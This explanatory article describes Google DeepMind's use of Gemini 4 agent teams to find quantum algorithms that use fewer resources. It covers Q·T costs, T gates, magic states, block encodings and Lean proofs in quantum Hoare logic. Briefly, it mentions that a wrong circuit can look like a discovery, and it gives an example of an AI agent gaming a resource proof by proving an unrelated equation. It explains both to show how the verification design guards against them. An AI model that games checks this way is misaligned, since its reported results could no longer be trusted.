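# Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 agent teams and formally verified quantum algorithms

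## What did Google announce, and which ideas does it rest on?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states. For some problems, above all simulating molecules and materials, physicists know quantum algorithms that should outperform any ordinary supercomputer. Most of these algorithms need machines far larger and more reliable than anyone has built. Better hardware and less demanding versions of the algorithms can both narrow that gap. Developing those versions has usually taken small groups of experts many years.

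In November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, reported that AI had done much of this work for five programs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of agents running on Gemini 4, Google's current family of large language models, searched for versions of known quantum algorithms that use fewer resources. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing and running code. Each new program comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct and that its resource use stays within a stated bound.

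The paper appeared on 9 November and reached its third version on 17 November. On 23 November, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) presented the work to a wider public on DeepMind's blog. Google also opened a repository called formal-quantum-computation on the code-sharing site GitHub. It contains the library in which the agents wrote their programs and proofs, the specifications (files that define what each program must do and how to count the resources it uses) and the finished solutions. Anyone with an ordinary computer can therefore recheck the proofs.

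The table lists the five results. Each baseline is the earlier algorithm that Google compared with its new one, and the fourth column shows resource use on a scale where the baseline is 100.

| Program | What it is for | Unit of cost | New cost (baseline = 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | Computing the inverse sine of a number held in qubits | Q·T | 0.34 | 290-fold |
| Fusion | Simulating how hot, dense matter slows a fast charged particle | Q·T | 8.5 | 11.8-fold |
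| Photochemistry | Simulating the nuclei and electrons of a light-sensitive molecule | Q·T | 12 | 8.22-fold |
| Cytochrome P450 | Finding energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | Q·T | 40 | 2.49-fold |
| Parallel search | Finding marked items in an unsorted collection | Expected query rounds | 39 at best | up to 2.57-fold |

These are all resource estimates. Nobody has run the simulations, and no existing quantum computer could. Q·T, the unit in four of the rows, is the peak number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a resource-intensive operation. Q·T falls from 4.98 × 10¹⁵ to 6.06 × 10¹⁴ for the photochemistry program and from 1.09 × 10¹² to 4.37 × 10¹¹ for the enzyme program. Both baselines already include later improvements to the published algorithms, so they are harder to beat. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news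 report on the blog post, the fusion program goes from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338 and the enzyme program from 481 to 333. The fusion program's qubit count falls only 1.3-fold, so the number of T gates must have dropped about nine-fold to produce the 11.8-fold overall reduction.

The blog post advertises "a 290x speedup for arcsin", as quoted in らぼまる's Japanese news item *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026). The word "speedup" can mislead, because the paper reports a 290-fold reduction in Q·T, a product of memory and operations, and part of such a reduction can come from using fewer qubits at the same speed.

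Search is scored differently from the other four problems. A program can ask a black box several questions at a time ("is this item marked?"), and its score is the expected number of rounds of questions. Other operations don't count, so a gain of 2.57 in rounds doesn't show whether the program uses fewer qubits or T gates. That gain is also the best result across many combinations of how many items are marked and how many questions fit in a round.

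### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b, called amplitudes, may be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to one. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², but doesn't reveal the amplitudes themselves. The measurement also ends the superposition, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

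Several qubits together have one amplitude for every string of bits they could show. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, from |000⟩ to |111⟩.

A gate is an elementary operation on a few qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates, perhaps with measurements in between. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Measuring after one Hadamard on |0⟩ would give 0 or 1 with equal chance. Applying a second Hadamard instead of measuring brings back |0⟩ with certainty, because the two routes to the outcome 1, one through |0⟩ with amplitude +½ and one through |1⟩ with amplitude −½, cancel. Ordinary probabilities can't cancel this way because they are never negative. Designers of quantum algorithms look for sequences of gates in which the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and a good part of the resources a quantum program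 uses goes into protecting that cancellation.

### Why a temporary result has to go

Every quantum gate is reversible, meaning that its output state determines its input state. Quantum mechanics requires this of any system that nobody measures or disturbs. Ordinary logic gates need not be reversible. For example, the AND of two bits is 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

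The Toffoli gate avoids this problem by using a third qubit, which it flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third qubit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Those two don't change, so no information is lost. Applying the gate again returns the third qubit to 0. A spare qubit that starts at 0 and provides working space for a computation is called an ancilla.

Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, point out that quantum programs are also restricted in how they handle branches. An ordinary program can check an intermediate value and skip the instructions that do not apply. In a quantum program, the value may be in superposition, and measuring it would destroy that superposition. The circuit therefore has to contain the gates for every branch, and every run executes all of them. Each temporary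 value also occupies qubits until the program erases it.

Why erase them at all, if the answer is already there? Take three qubits. The first is in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the second is 1, and the third is an ancilla at 0:

(|010⟩ + |110⟩)/√2

Suppose the algorithm next applies a Hadamard gate to the first qubit. From the current state, this produces |010⟩, so measuring the first qubit always gives 0.

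Now let the program compute the AND of the first two qubits along the way, with a Toffoli, and leave it lying there. The state becomes

(|010⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

and the same Hadamard on the first qubit gives

½ (|010⟩ + |110⟩ + |011⟩ − |111⟩).

The first qubit is now measured as 1 in half of all runs. The amplitudes +½ and −½ should have cancelled, but they belong to |110⟩ and |111⟩, which differ in the ancilla, and amplitudes cancel only within the same state. The value left in the ancilla has made a certain result random, even though every gate on the first qubit was correct. The first qubit and the ancilla are entangled. Ignoring or discarding the ancilla does not help, because its value still records what the first qubit was.

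Applying the Toffoli again before the Hadamard fixes this. The second Toffoli returns the ancilla to 0 and the state to (|010⟩ + |110⟩)/√2, so after the Hadamard the first qubit gives 0 every time. Programmers call this uncomputation. A real program does something useful between the two Toffolis, such as applying another gate that acts only when the AND is 1.

The program can also clear an AND with fewer resources by applying a Hadamard to the ancilla and then measuring it. The outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the inputs were, so the measurement does not reveal them. If the outcome is 0, the other qubits need no correction. If it is 1, the sign of the amplitude is wrong wherever both inputs are 1, and the program corrects it with one gate on the two inputs that takes few resources. Google's resource estimates assume this method.

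For the proofs, Shirobokov and colleagues had to define the requirement for clean ancillas precisely. In their library, a subroutine meets it if, whenever its ancillas start at 0, it performs exactly the intended operation on the remaining qubits and returns all its ancillas to 0. Such a subroutine can be used in a larger program without disrupting the cancellations there.

### Logical qubits and expensive gates

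The discussion so far has assumed perfect qubits. Anthropic, a rival AI company, reports in *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), an account of its work on circuits, that existing machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits and that these are prone to error. The enzyme program contains more than a billion T gates, so present error rates would ruin it almost at once.

Engineers plan to deal with this by error correction, spreading the state of one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable "physical" qubits and repeatedly checking those for signs of a fault. In common designs, one logical qubit takes hundreds of physical ones. All the qubit counts in Google's results are of logical qubits, so a machine with 4,338 physical qubits would be far too small to run the fusion program.

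Error correction also makes some gates require far more resources than others. The Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard and the controlled-NOT (flip one qubit if another is 1), require relatively few. For many of them, the control software records the change and reinterprets later measurements, without any physical operation. Shirobokov and colleagues leave all Clifford gates out of their resource count.

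Clifford gates are not enough to build every quantum program, so designers usually add the T gate. It leaves |0⟩ alone and multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn in the complex plane. In the usual schemes, each T gate consumes a specially prepared, high-quality quantum state called a magic state, which takes time and many physical qubits to make. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026), a study of how to remove T gates from circuits, treats their number as the standard first measure of overhead but warns that it does not by itself determine running time or the number of physical qubits.

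A Toffoli gate is not a Clifford gate either. Google counts it as four T gates, assuming that it writes into a clean ancilla and that the program later clears the ancilla by measurement. Arithmetic on a quantum computer consists largely of ANDs, which Toffoli gates compute, so they account for much of a program's T-gate count.

### Why nobody can simply test the circuit

A programmer can check a shortened program by running it and the original and comparing the results, but this isn't feasible for a large quantum circuit. The direct way to simulate n qubits on an ordinary computer is to store all 2ⁿ amplitudes and update them gate by gate. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 50 qubits need about 18 petabytes, which is already a problem for the largest supercomputers, and each additional qubit doubles that. The new enzyme circuit, the smallest of the three scientific simulations, has 333 qubits and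 so about 10¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than the perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Better methods exist for special kinds of circuit. An ordinary computer can easily simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates, even on thousands of qubits, and it can handle a few T gates, but not a billion. It can also check a circuit that does only reversible logic, one input at a time, because each input string of bits produces a definite output string. The arcsin routine is close enough to reversible logic for numerical tests to be useful. Nobody knows an efficient method for circuits in general, and most experts think none exists. If one did, ordinary computers could do the work of quantum computers, and there would be little reason to build quantum computers.

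A quantum circuit can pass tests on ten qubits and still be wrong on three hundred, for instance because rounding errors build up or a register overflows only at full size. Today's quantum processors are too small and too noisy to test the full-size circuit directly.

This has held back automated search in particular. AI systems have made progress in mathematics and computer science with a simple loop in which a language model proposes a solution, a program scores it, and the model tries to improve on the best so far. The loop depends on a reliable score. Without one, a circuit that uses few resources because it is wrong looks like a discovery. Gu and colleagues note that designers of automatic circuit optimisers have usually kept to a fixed list of rewriting rules known to preserve what a circuit does. This is safe but yields only variations on the starting circuit.

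Shirobokov and colleagues replace testing with proof. The agents may change a circuit in any way, but they must prove that the result meets the specification and its resource bound. They write the proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every step. The proof can cover all 2ⁿ amplitudes without listing them, just as a proof that a + b = b + a covers all numbers without trying any.

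## How is the cost of a quantum program estimated before a machine can run it?

The resource bound in each proof comes from counting gates and qubits. A circuit is a list of operations, often with instructions to repeat parts of it, so an ordinary computer can add up the gates of each kind and find the largest number of qubits in use at once. For every program except search, Shirobokov and colleagues use Q·T, where Q is the peak number of logical qubits, including ancillas, and T is the number of T gates.

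At four T gates per Toffoli, a circuit with 50 qubits and 1,000 Toffoli gates has T = 4,000, so Q·T is 50 × 4,000 = 200,000. Adding 10,000 Clifford gates or measurements would not change that figure. Because Q is the peak number of qubits in use, an extra ancilla would not change it either if the circuit can borrow one of the 50 qubits while it is clean and idle. If the circuit applies 100 T gates after one measurement outcome and 300 after the other, T includes the larger number, 300.

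### Why T gates set the price

The measure assumes the surface code, an error-correcting code that needs only a flat grid of physical qubits, each interacting with its nearest neighbours. Litinski (2018) explains in *A Game of Surface Codes* why Clifford gates need almost no extra resources in this code. A compiler can move every Clifford gate to the end of the circuit and merge it into the final measurements. This turns each T gate it passes into a related operation that may act on several qubits at once, so the machine executes one such operation for each original T gate and no Clifford gates.

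T gates have no such shortcut because each one consumes a magic state, (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2. The machine applies a controlled-NOT between the data qubit and the magic state, measures the magic state and, depending on the outcome, applies a Clifford correction to the data qubit.

For a long time the standard way to make good magic states was distillation. The machine runs a checking circuit on several noisy copies and discards the batch if the check fails. In *Encoding Electronic Spectra in Quantum Circuits with Linear T Complexity*, Babbush, Gidney and colleagues (2018) estimated that distillation needs hundreds of thousands of physical qubits and typically more than 100 rounds of error detection per state. The machine could run all the Clifford gates while it waited for magic states, so the team approximated a program's running time as the number of T gates times the time to make one magic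 state.

That estimate is now dated. In *Magic state cultivation*, Gidney, Shutty and Jones (2024) start from one small encoded state and make it larger and more reliable in stages. This takes roughly as many physical gates as a controlled-NOT of the same reliability. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* describes the method as one of the least resource-intensive known.

That 2026 study also describes how the machine repeatedly tests the small encoded state with physical T gates and keeps it only if it passes every test.

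Counting only T gates is still mostly reasonable even if a magic state takes no more work than a controlled-NOT, because Litinski's compilation removes the controlled-NOTs and leaves the T gates, which still set the number of steps. The T count also affects reliability, since each magic state may be faulty. Gidney and colleagues suggest that cultivation may make further distillation unnecessary in practice. With one physical error per thousand operations, they estimate an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per magic state. A program with 10¹¹ T gates, about the size of the fusion simulation, would then use about 200 faulty magic states. Halving the physical noise lowers the error rate to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the expected number of faults to four. At that lower noise level, the enzyme program, with little more than a billion T gates, would usually run without a fault, but the larger simulations would still need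 better magic states.

### Why a Toffoli counts as four T gates

The textbook Toffoli uses seven T gates. *Novel constructions for the fault-tolerant Toffoli gate* (2012) built an exact version with four, using an ancilla and a measurement. Gidney (2017), in *Halving the cost of quantum addition*, then applied the idea to ANDs that a program computes and later erases. Computing the AND takes four T gates, and erasing it by measurement takes none. The two steps together had previously taken eight, so the T count for adding two n-bit numbers fell from about 8n to 4n. Gidney cites a proof that a single Toffoli needs at least four T gates, but the proof doesn't rule out a lower average across a large group of Toffolis.

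Erasing an individual AND takes no T gates, but undoing a larger operation built from ANDs can. *Sum-of-squares compilation of matrix-model dynamics for NISQ and fault-tolerant hardware* (2026) gives the example of an adder. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 31 ANDs, or 124 T gates, and the adder erases those ANDs before it finishes. To undo the addition later, the program must compute them all again, which takes another 124 T gates.

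### Why multiply the two counts?

A designer can usually save T gates by using more qubits, or save qubits by using more T gates. Suppose someone changes the 50-qubit circuit to store more intermediate results, so that it needs 2,500 T gates but 100 qubits. Q·T rises from 200,000 to 250,000. Another version erases results early and recomputes them, which takes 40 qubits and 6,000 T gates, for a Q·T of 240,000. An automated search that minimized only T gates would choose the 100-qubit version and keep adding qubits, while one that minimized only qubits would recompute everything. A search that minimized Q·T would keep the original circuit over either version, because both have a higher Q·T.

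The product of T and Q also has a physical meaning. If a machine makes magic states at a steady rate and uses them one at a time, T is proportional to the running time and Q to the size of the memory. Their product then grows with the spacetime volume, which is the amount of machine a program occupies multiplied by its running time.

Gidney's adder shows why an estimate should count spare qubits, or ancillas. The adder saves 4n T gates but holds about n ancillas while it runs, and their physical qubits could otherwise be making magic states. Using 2017 estimates, Gidney valued holding one ancilla for one measurement step at 1/480 of a magic state. The adder therefore used the equivalent of n²/480 + 4n magic states, against 8n for the older adder, and lost its advantage beyond 1,920 bits. Gidney cautioned that this crossover would move as making magic states or storing qubits took fewer resources.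 Under the simpler Q·T measure, halving the qubits always counts as much as halving the T gates.

### From a Hamiltonian to a number of steps

The three scientific simulations start from a Hamiltonian, H, the operator that describes a system's possible energies and how it changes in time. A state with a definite energy E acquires a phase e^(−iEt) after time t, in suitable units. If a state mixes several energies, each part acquires a different phase, and we see the changing interference between the parts as motion. To simulate the system, a circuit must reproduce the operation e^(−iHt).

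H itself is generally not a reversible operation, so no sequence of gates applies it directly. The usual approach, which Babbush and colleagues set out in detail, is to write it as a weighted sum of simple operations that are reversible:

H = w₀H₀ + w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

The weights are positive, and each operation undoes itself when applied twice. The sum of the weights is the one-norm, λ.

Consider a single qubit with H = 3Z + 1X. Z reverses the sign of the amplitude of |1⟩, and X exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. Here λ = 3 + 1 = 4, and the system's two energies are ±√10, or about ±3.16. A circuit can represent this Hamiltonian with one additional qubit, the index:

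1. PREPARE puts the index into √¾|0⟩ + √¼|1⟩, so that the squared amplitudes match the weights divided by λ.
2. SELECT applies Z to the system where the index is 0 and X where it is 1.
3. The circuit undoes PREPARE.

In the part of the state where the index has returned to 0, the operator ¾Z + ¼X, which equals H/4, has acted on the system. This is called a block encoding because H/λ forms one block of a larger, reversible operation. This construction has to divide by λ because a reversible operation can't increase the total size of the amplitudes, and H would multiply some states by 3.16.

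The rest of the state has index 1 and cannot be used directly. For a system with energy √10, a measurement would give index 1 with probability 1 − 10/16, or 3/8. A computation with millions of repetitions would almost never finish if it measured the index each time and restarted after every failure. The circuit instead follows SELECT with a reflection, which reverses the sign of every part of the index state except the one that PREPARE creates. SELECT and the reflection together make one walk step. On a state of energy E, a walk step acts exactly as a rotation by the angle arccos(E/λ). In the example, the angles are about 38° for the upper energy and 142° for the lower one.

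These angles contain the energies, but they are not the phases that time evolution requires. Quantum signal processing makes the conversion by inserting rotations of a control qubit between the walk steps. The angles of those rotations define a polynomial in E/λ whose degree equals the number of walk steps, and designers choose one that closely follows e^(−iEt). The larger λt is, the faster this function oscillates over the possible values of E/λ, and the higher the degree must be. For the fusion baseline, Shirobokov and colleagues use the formula

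steps = λt + 1.04 × (λt)^(1/3) × (log₂(1/ε))^(2/3),

where ε is the permitted error. With λ = 4, t = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives 400 + 27 = 427 steps. At ten million steps the second term adds less than 0.01%, so the step count is practically λ times the simulated time.

The enzyme calculation finds energies, so it has no simulated time. It uses phase estimation, which measures the rotation angle of the walk step directly. This takes about πλ/(2ε) steps, where ε is now the error in energy. Finding the example's energies to within 0.01 would take about 628 steps. The enzyme circuit works on the same principle but replaces λ with a smaller effective value.

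In each case, the T count is roughly the number of walk steps times the number of T gates per step, and designers can try to reduce either one. λ depends on both the physics and how they write the Hamiltonian. The same H, 3Z + X, can be written as √10 times the single operation (3Z + X)/√10, which also undoes itself when applied twice. This lowers λ from 4 to 3.16 and cuts the number of steps by 21%. But the operation involves a rotation by an angle that Clifford gates can't produce, so the circuit has to approximate it with a string of T and Clifford gates in every step. The fusion program makes a similar trade, using far fewer steps but more T gates in each.

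### Lookup tables and alias sampling

Realistic Hamiltonians have many more than two terms, and the circuit needs their weights and other data while the index is in superposition. It reads them from a lookup table called QROM (quantum read-only memory). If the index is in a superposition of 5 and 6, the output holds entry 5 in the part of the state where the index is 5 and entry 6 in the part where it is 6.

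The circuit goes through the addresses in order. For each one, it computes a flag qubit that is 1 only if the index holds that address, then uses controlled-NOTs to write the entry if the flag is 1. Flags for similar addresses share work. Addresses such as 158 and 159 differ only in their last bit, so the circuit combines the other bits once and uses the result for both. With this sharing throughout, a table of L entries takes L − 1 ANDs, or 4L − 4 T gates. Eight entries take 28 T gates, whether each is one bit long or a hundred, because controlled-NOTs use no T gates. Longer entries need more qubits to hold the output. *Efficient Block Encodings for Ensembles of Molecular Hamiltonians* (2026) adds that the number of T gates grows in proportion to the number of entries only when the addresses run without gaps.

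In *Fault-tolerant quantum algorithms for simulating atomic nuclei* (2026), table lookups are the most resource-intensive routine in both PREPARE and SELECT, and the design uses extra clean ancillas to reduce their Toffoli count. A search that didn't penalize qubit use could keep adding workspace for these lookups to save a few more gates.

PREPARE also has to create unequal amplitudes, and giving each of a thousand weights its own precise rotation would take many T gates. Alias sampling avoids this. It starts with equal amplitudes for all the indices and looks up a threshold and an alternative index for each. It then compares the threshold with a register that holds an equal superposition of numbers. The circuit keeps the original index where the register's number is below the threshold and swaps in the alternative everywhere else.

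For the weights 3 and 1, indices 0 and 1 each start with probability ½. Index 0 never changes, and index 1 changes to 0 half the time. Index 0 therefore ends up with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾ and index 1 with ¼, matching the 3:1 weights. Extra qubits record whether a 0 was there from the start or came from a 1. This information would normally spoil the interference, but it does no harm here because SELECT uses only the index and the circuit keeps the extra qubits until it undoes PREPARE.

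Babbush and colleagues' version takes about 4(L + μ) T gates, plus a small term, for L weights and thresholds of μ bits. A thousand weights at 20 bits take roughly 4,080 T gates, and each further bit of precision adds only about four. Earlier methods needed extra gates for every weight to increase precision.

### Where Q·T misleads

Q·T tracks running time only if the machine applies T gates one after another. Litinski works through a computation with 100 logical qubits and 10⁸ T gates on three possible machines, assuming one physical error per 10,000 operations and error-correction cycles of one microsecond. The last column is the number of physical qubits multiplied by the time.

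| Machine | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One magic-state factory | 55,000 | 4 hours | 220,000 |
| Eleven factories | 120,000 | 22 minutes | 44,000 |
| Many T gates at once | 330 million | 1 second | about 92,000 |

Q·T is 10¹⁰ in every row, while the real spacetime volume varies fivefold. The one-second run is possible because the T gates fall into a million layers (the T depth), and the machine can execute the roughly one hundred gates in each layer together. On such a machine, a program with twice the T gates but half the layers could finish sooner, even though its Q·T would be twice as high.

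Q·T also counts every qubit equally, whether busy or idle. Gidney noted in 2017 that idle qubits could be stored in a compact form that uses a sixth as many physical qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues mention newer error-correcting codes and machines with long-range connections that would make storage even more compact. With such storage, Q·T would overstate the resources needed by programs that mostly hold data and work on a little of it at a time.

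They reply to these objections that all three scientific simulations reduce both Q and T, so they improve under any weighting that rewards less of each. This is correct, but the size of the gain still depends on the weighting. The photochemistry program uses about an eighth as many T gates but less than 3% fewer qubits. Shirobokov and colleagues expect early machines to be short of qubits, and the program would be hardly any easier to fit on such a machine. The argument also doesn't extend to T depth, because a circuit with fewer T gates can still have more layers of them.

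### What the estimates leave out

Q·T describes a logical circuit and leaves out the choice of error-correcting code, the magic-state factories, the routing of operations between distant qubits and the physical layout. These can considerably change the size and speed of the computation. In Litinski's designs, a compact layout holds 100 logical qubits in 153 surface-code patches but needs up to nine time steps for each magic state it uses. A layout that needs only one time step per magic state takes about 230 patches. Neither patch count includes the factories.

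The simulation estimates also omit the work of preparing the initial state. For fusion, Shirobokov and colleagues leave out this preparation and the final readout as negligible. For photochemistry, they follow the baseline and omit both, on the grounds that time evolution takes orders of magnitude more work than preparation. The enzyme estimate assumes that the computer starts in a state with exactly one energy. In practice it would start from an approximation of that state, and a run would give the desired energy only with a probability equal to the squared overlap between the two. If that probability were 0.1, finding the energy would take ten runs on average, each with its own preparation.

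The full fusion calculation also needs repetition. It takes 500 runs, and the headline Q·T is the average for one. Google counts the baseline the same way, so this does not affect the 11.8-fold ratio. However, leaving out work that is the same in the old and new programs overstates the overall saving. For instance, if preparation took a tenth as long as the old simulation, making the simulation eight times faster would make the whole job only about five times faster.

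## How can a program too large to test be proved correct?

A low Q·T is useless if the circuit computes the wrong thing, and the three simulations are far too large to test on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer would only partly solve this problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that programmers can't pause a quantum program and inspect its state without changing it, or copy an unknown state to study it separately. A proof avoids both problems because it doesn't require running the program.

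### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its users write definitions, statements and proofs in the same formal language. Each statement is a type, just as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same kind of task as checking that a program never puts text where a number belongs. Lean's small trusted core, called the kernel, does this checking.

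Two X gates in a row on every qubit leave any state unchanged. A short calculation proves this for one qubit. If it holds for n qubits, it also holds for n + 1, because the extra pair of gates acts only on the extra qubit. Together, these two steps prove it for every number of qubits. Proofs about real circuits are far longer, but they also combine general facts about small parts into facts about the whole.

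According to *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026), a reader of an accepted proof has to trust only that the kernel is correct and that the formal statement captures the intended claim. Google's library builds on Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, which now has close to two million lines. It also builds on *Quantum Information in Lean*, a collection of definitions and proofs that became part of a larger physics library in March 2026. Both supply basic objects such as matrices and quantum states, but Shirobokov and colleagues still needed a language for writing quantum programs and a logic for reasoning about them.

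### Hoare triples

The logic extends a method that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969 for ordinary programs. Google's library uses a modified version of the quantum logic that Feng and Ying worked out in *Quantum Hoare logic with classical variables* (2020).

A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} consists of a precondition P, a program S and a postcondition Q. It means that if P holds before S runs, Q holds afterwards. For example,

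{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

is a true triple. In the weaker version, partial correctness, Q only has to hold if the program stops, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple. Total correctness also requires the program to stop, and Google's library uses this version.

The usual way to prove a triple is to work backwards. If x ≥ 1 must hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≥ 1 must hold before it, so x ≥ 0. This is the weakest precondition because it admits every starting state from which the program succeeds. The condition x ≥ 5 would also guarantee success, but it rules out starting values that work. With several instructions, the weakest precondition of the last becomes the postcondition of the one before it. If a program doubles x and then adds 1, and the result must be at least 7, then x must be at least 6 before the addition and at least 3 before the doubling.

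### Conditions that hold to a degree

In the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the condition "the qubit is 1" is neither true nor false. In *Quantum Weakest Preconditions*, D'Hondt and Panangaden therefore assigned each condition a number between 0 and 1, called its expectation. For "the qubit is 1", the expectation is |b|², the probability that a measurement gives 1.

A quantum condition is a Hermitian matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and its expectation in the state |ψ⟩ is ⟨ψ|M|ψ⟩. For example, the condition "the qubit is 1" is the matrix |1⟩⟨1|. As *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Quantum Programs (Extended Version)* (2018) explains, the identity matrix represents "true", because its expectation is always 1, and the zero matrix represents "false".

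Conditions take matrix form because an arbitrary function from states to numbers could distinguish between outputs that no measurement can tell apart. D'Hondt and Panangaden give the example of a function that is 0 for |0⟩ and |1⟩ but 1 for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Suppose one machine outputs |0⟩ or |1⟩ with equal probability, and another does the same with the other two states. The function averages 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second, although their outputs are indistinguishable. A condition in matrix form always has the same average for both.

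A quantum triple {M} S {N} means that, for every starting state, the expectation of N after program S runs is at least the expectation of M before it. For example, if M has expectation 0.9 before the program, N has expectation at least 0.9 after it, and if M has expectation 1, N is certain.

For a gate U, the weakest precondition of N is the matrix U†NU, where U† is the gate that undoes U. Two examples use the postcondition "the qubit is 1":

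- With an X gate, the weakest precondition is X|1⟩⟨1|X = |0⟩⟨0|, or "the qubit is 0". This is what one would expect of a gate that exchanges the two.
- With a Hadamard gate, it is the condition "the qubit is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2". The state |0⟩ meets this condition with expectation ½, so from |0⟩ the postcondition also holds with expectation ½.

The minus sign in the second answer matters if another Hadamard comes before this one. Working back through that gate too turns the condition into "the qubit is 1", which |0⟩ meets with expectation 0. So two Hadamards never take 0 to 1, which agrees with the cancellation described earlier. Working this out requires the whole matrix from the first step, not just the number ½.

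### Measurements, branches and loops

Google's language has nine constructions. A program can do nothing, abort, assign a value to a classical variable, reset the quantum register to zero, apply a gate, or measure and store the outcome in a classical variable. It can also run two programs in sequence, branch on a classical condition, or repeat a program while a classical condition holds. Classical variables hold integers, and all the qubits form a single register.

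The classical part is there because real quantum programs often act on measurement outcomes. For example, a program that clears an ancilla by measuring it applies a correction only if the outcome is 1. Feng and Ying describe the state of such a program as a list that contains, for each possible set of values of the classical variables, a quantum state weighted by the probability of reaching it. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the difference is the chance that the program never finishes.

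A short program shows how the backward method handles measurement and branching:

1. Measure the qubit and store the outcome in x.
2. If x = 1, apply an X gate.

Let the postcondition be "the qubit is 0". Before step 2, the qubit must be 1 if x = 1 and 0 if x = 0. The rule for measurement then adds the contributions from the two outcomes, |0⟩⟨0| + |1⟩⟨1|. The sum is the identity matrix, which represents "true". This proves that the program resets the qubit to 0 from any starting state, without checking the infinitely many starting states separately.

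The library defines the weakest precondition of a loop as the upper limit of a sequence of conditions, one for each maximum number of rounds. Suppose x starts at 0 and the qubit in |0⟩, and the program repeats "apply a Hadamard, measure, store the outcome in x" for as long as x = 0. The condition "x = 1" holds at the end with expectation ½ if the program may run the loop body at most once, ¾ if at most twice, and ⅞ if at most three times. The expectation rises to 1 in the limit, so the loop stops with probability 1 even though no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

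Circuit designers use loops like this to save T gates. Ren and colleagues verified a program that tries to apply a particular gate, measures an ancilla to see whether it succeeded, and tries again if it didn't. They proved that the program succeeds within N attempts with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ, which is over 98% for three attempts.

Shirobokov and colleagues had to build the backward calculation from scratch because Lean's existing tools for verifying programs assume that conditions combine as ordinary ones do. Any two ordinary conditions A and B have a weakest condition that implies both, namely "A and B", but two quantum conditions may have none. The rule for loops needs only an upper limit for every sequence of conditions that keeps getting weaker, and quantum conditions do have this.

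The team also proved in Lean that the rules are correct. For every program, starting state and postcondition, the expectation of the computed weakest precondition at the start equals the expectation of the postcondition at the end. An agent therefore can't introduce an error by using the rules.

### Clean ancillas as a triple

A triple can also express the requirement that a subroutine does its job and leaves its ancillas clean. Let U be the intended operation on the main qubits. The subroutine meets the requirement if, for every condition M on those qubits, this triple holds:

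- **Precondition:** the ancillas are 0, and M would hold if someone applied U.
- **Program:** the subroutine.
- **Postcondition:** the ancillas are 0, and M holds.

The triple requires M to hold at least as often as it would after U, and it requires the same of "not M". The two expectations can't add up to more than 1, so each must equal its value under U. Because this is true for every M, the subroutine acts exactly as U does.

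Suppose a subroutine uses a Toffoli gate to write the AND of two qubits into an ancilla, and must leave the two qubits unchanged and return the ancilla to 0. Applying the gate twice passes, but applying it once fails because the ancilla ends at 1 when both inputs are 1. Measuring the ancilla after a single Toffoli and resetting it to 0 fixes this, but the subroutine still fails. If the first qubit starts in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the second is 1, the measurement reveals the first qubit's value and destroys its superposition. The condition "the first qubit is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2" then has expectation ½ instead of the required 1. A check of only the ancilla, or only of inputs that are definite 0s and 1s, would miss this error.

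### Proving the cost

A search for better programs has to compare the resources they use, so the library must prove each program's resource use as well as its correctness. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, describes how a proof of resource use can go wrong. Three controlled-NOT gates can exchange the states of two qubits. An AI agent might prove that a circuit makes this exchange, then try to establish its gate count by proving that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean would accept both proofs, but the second has nothing to do with the circuit.

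Google's library computes the gate count from the circuit itself. A circuit is a data structure built from nine kinds of gate, including the Clifford gates, the T gate and the Toffoli. A Lean function goes through the circuit and counts each kind separately, so a specification can assign any weight to each kind. At each branch, the function takes the larger count, which gives a worst-case bound. The circuit's type records the number of qubits.

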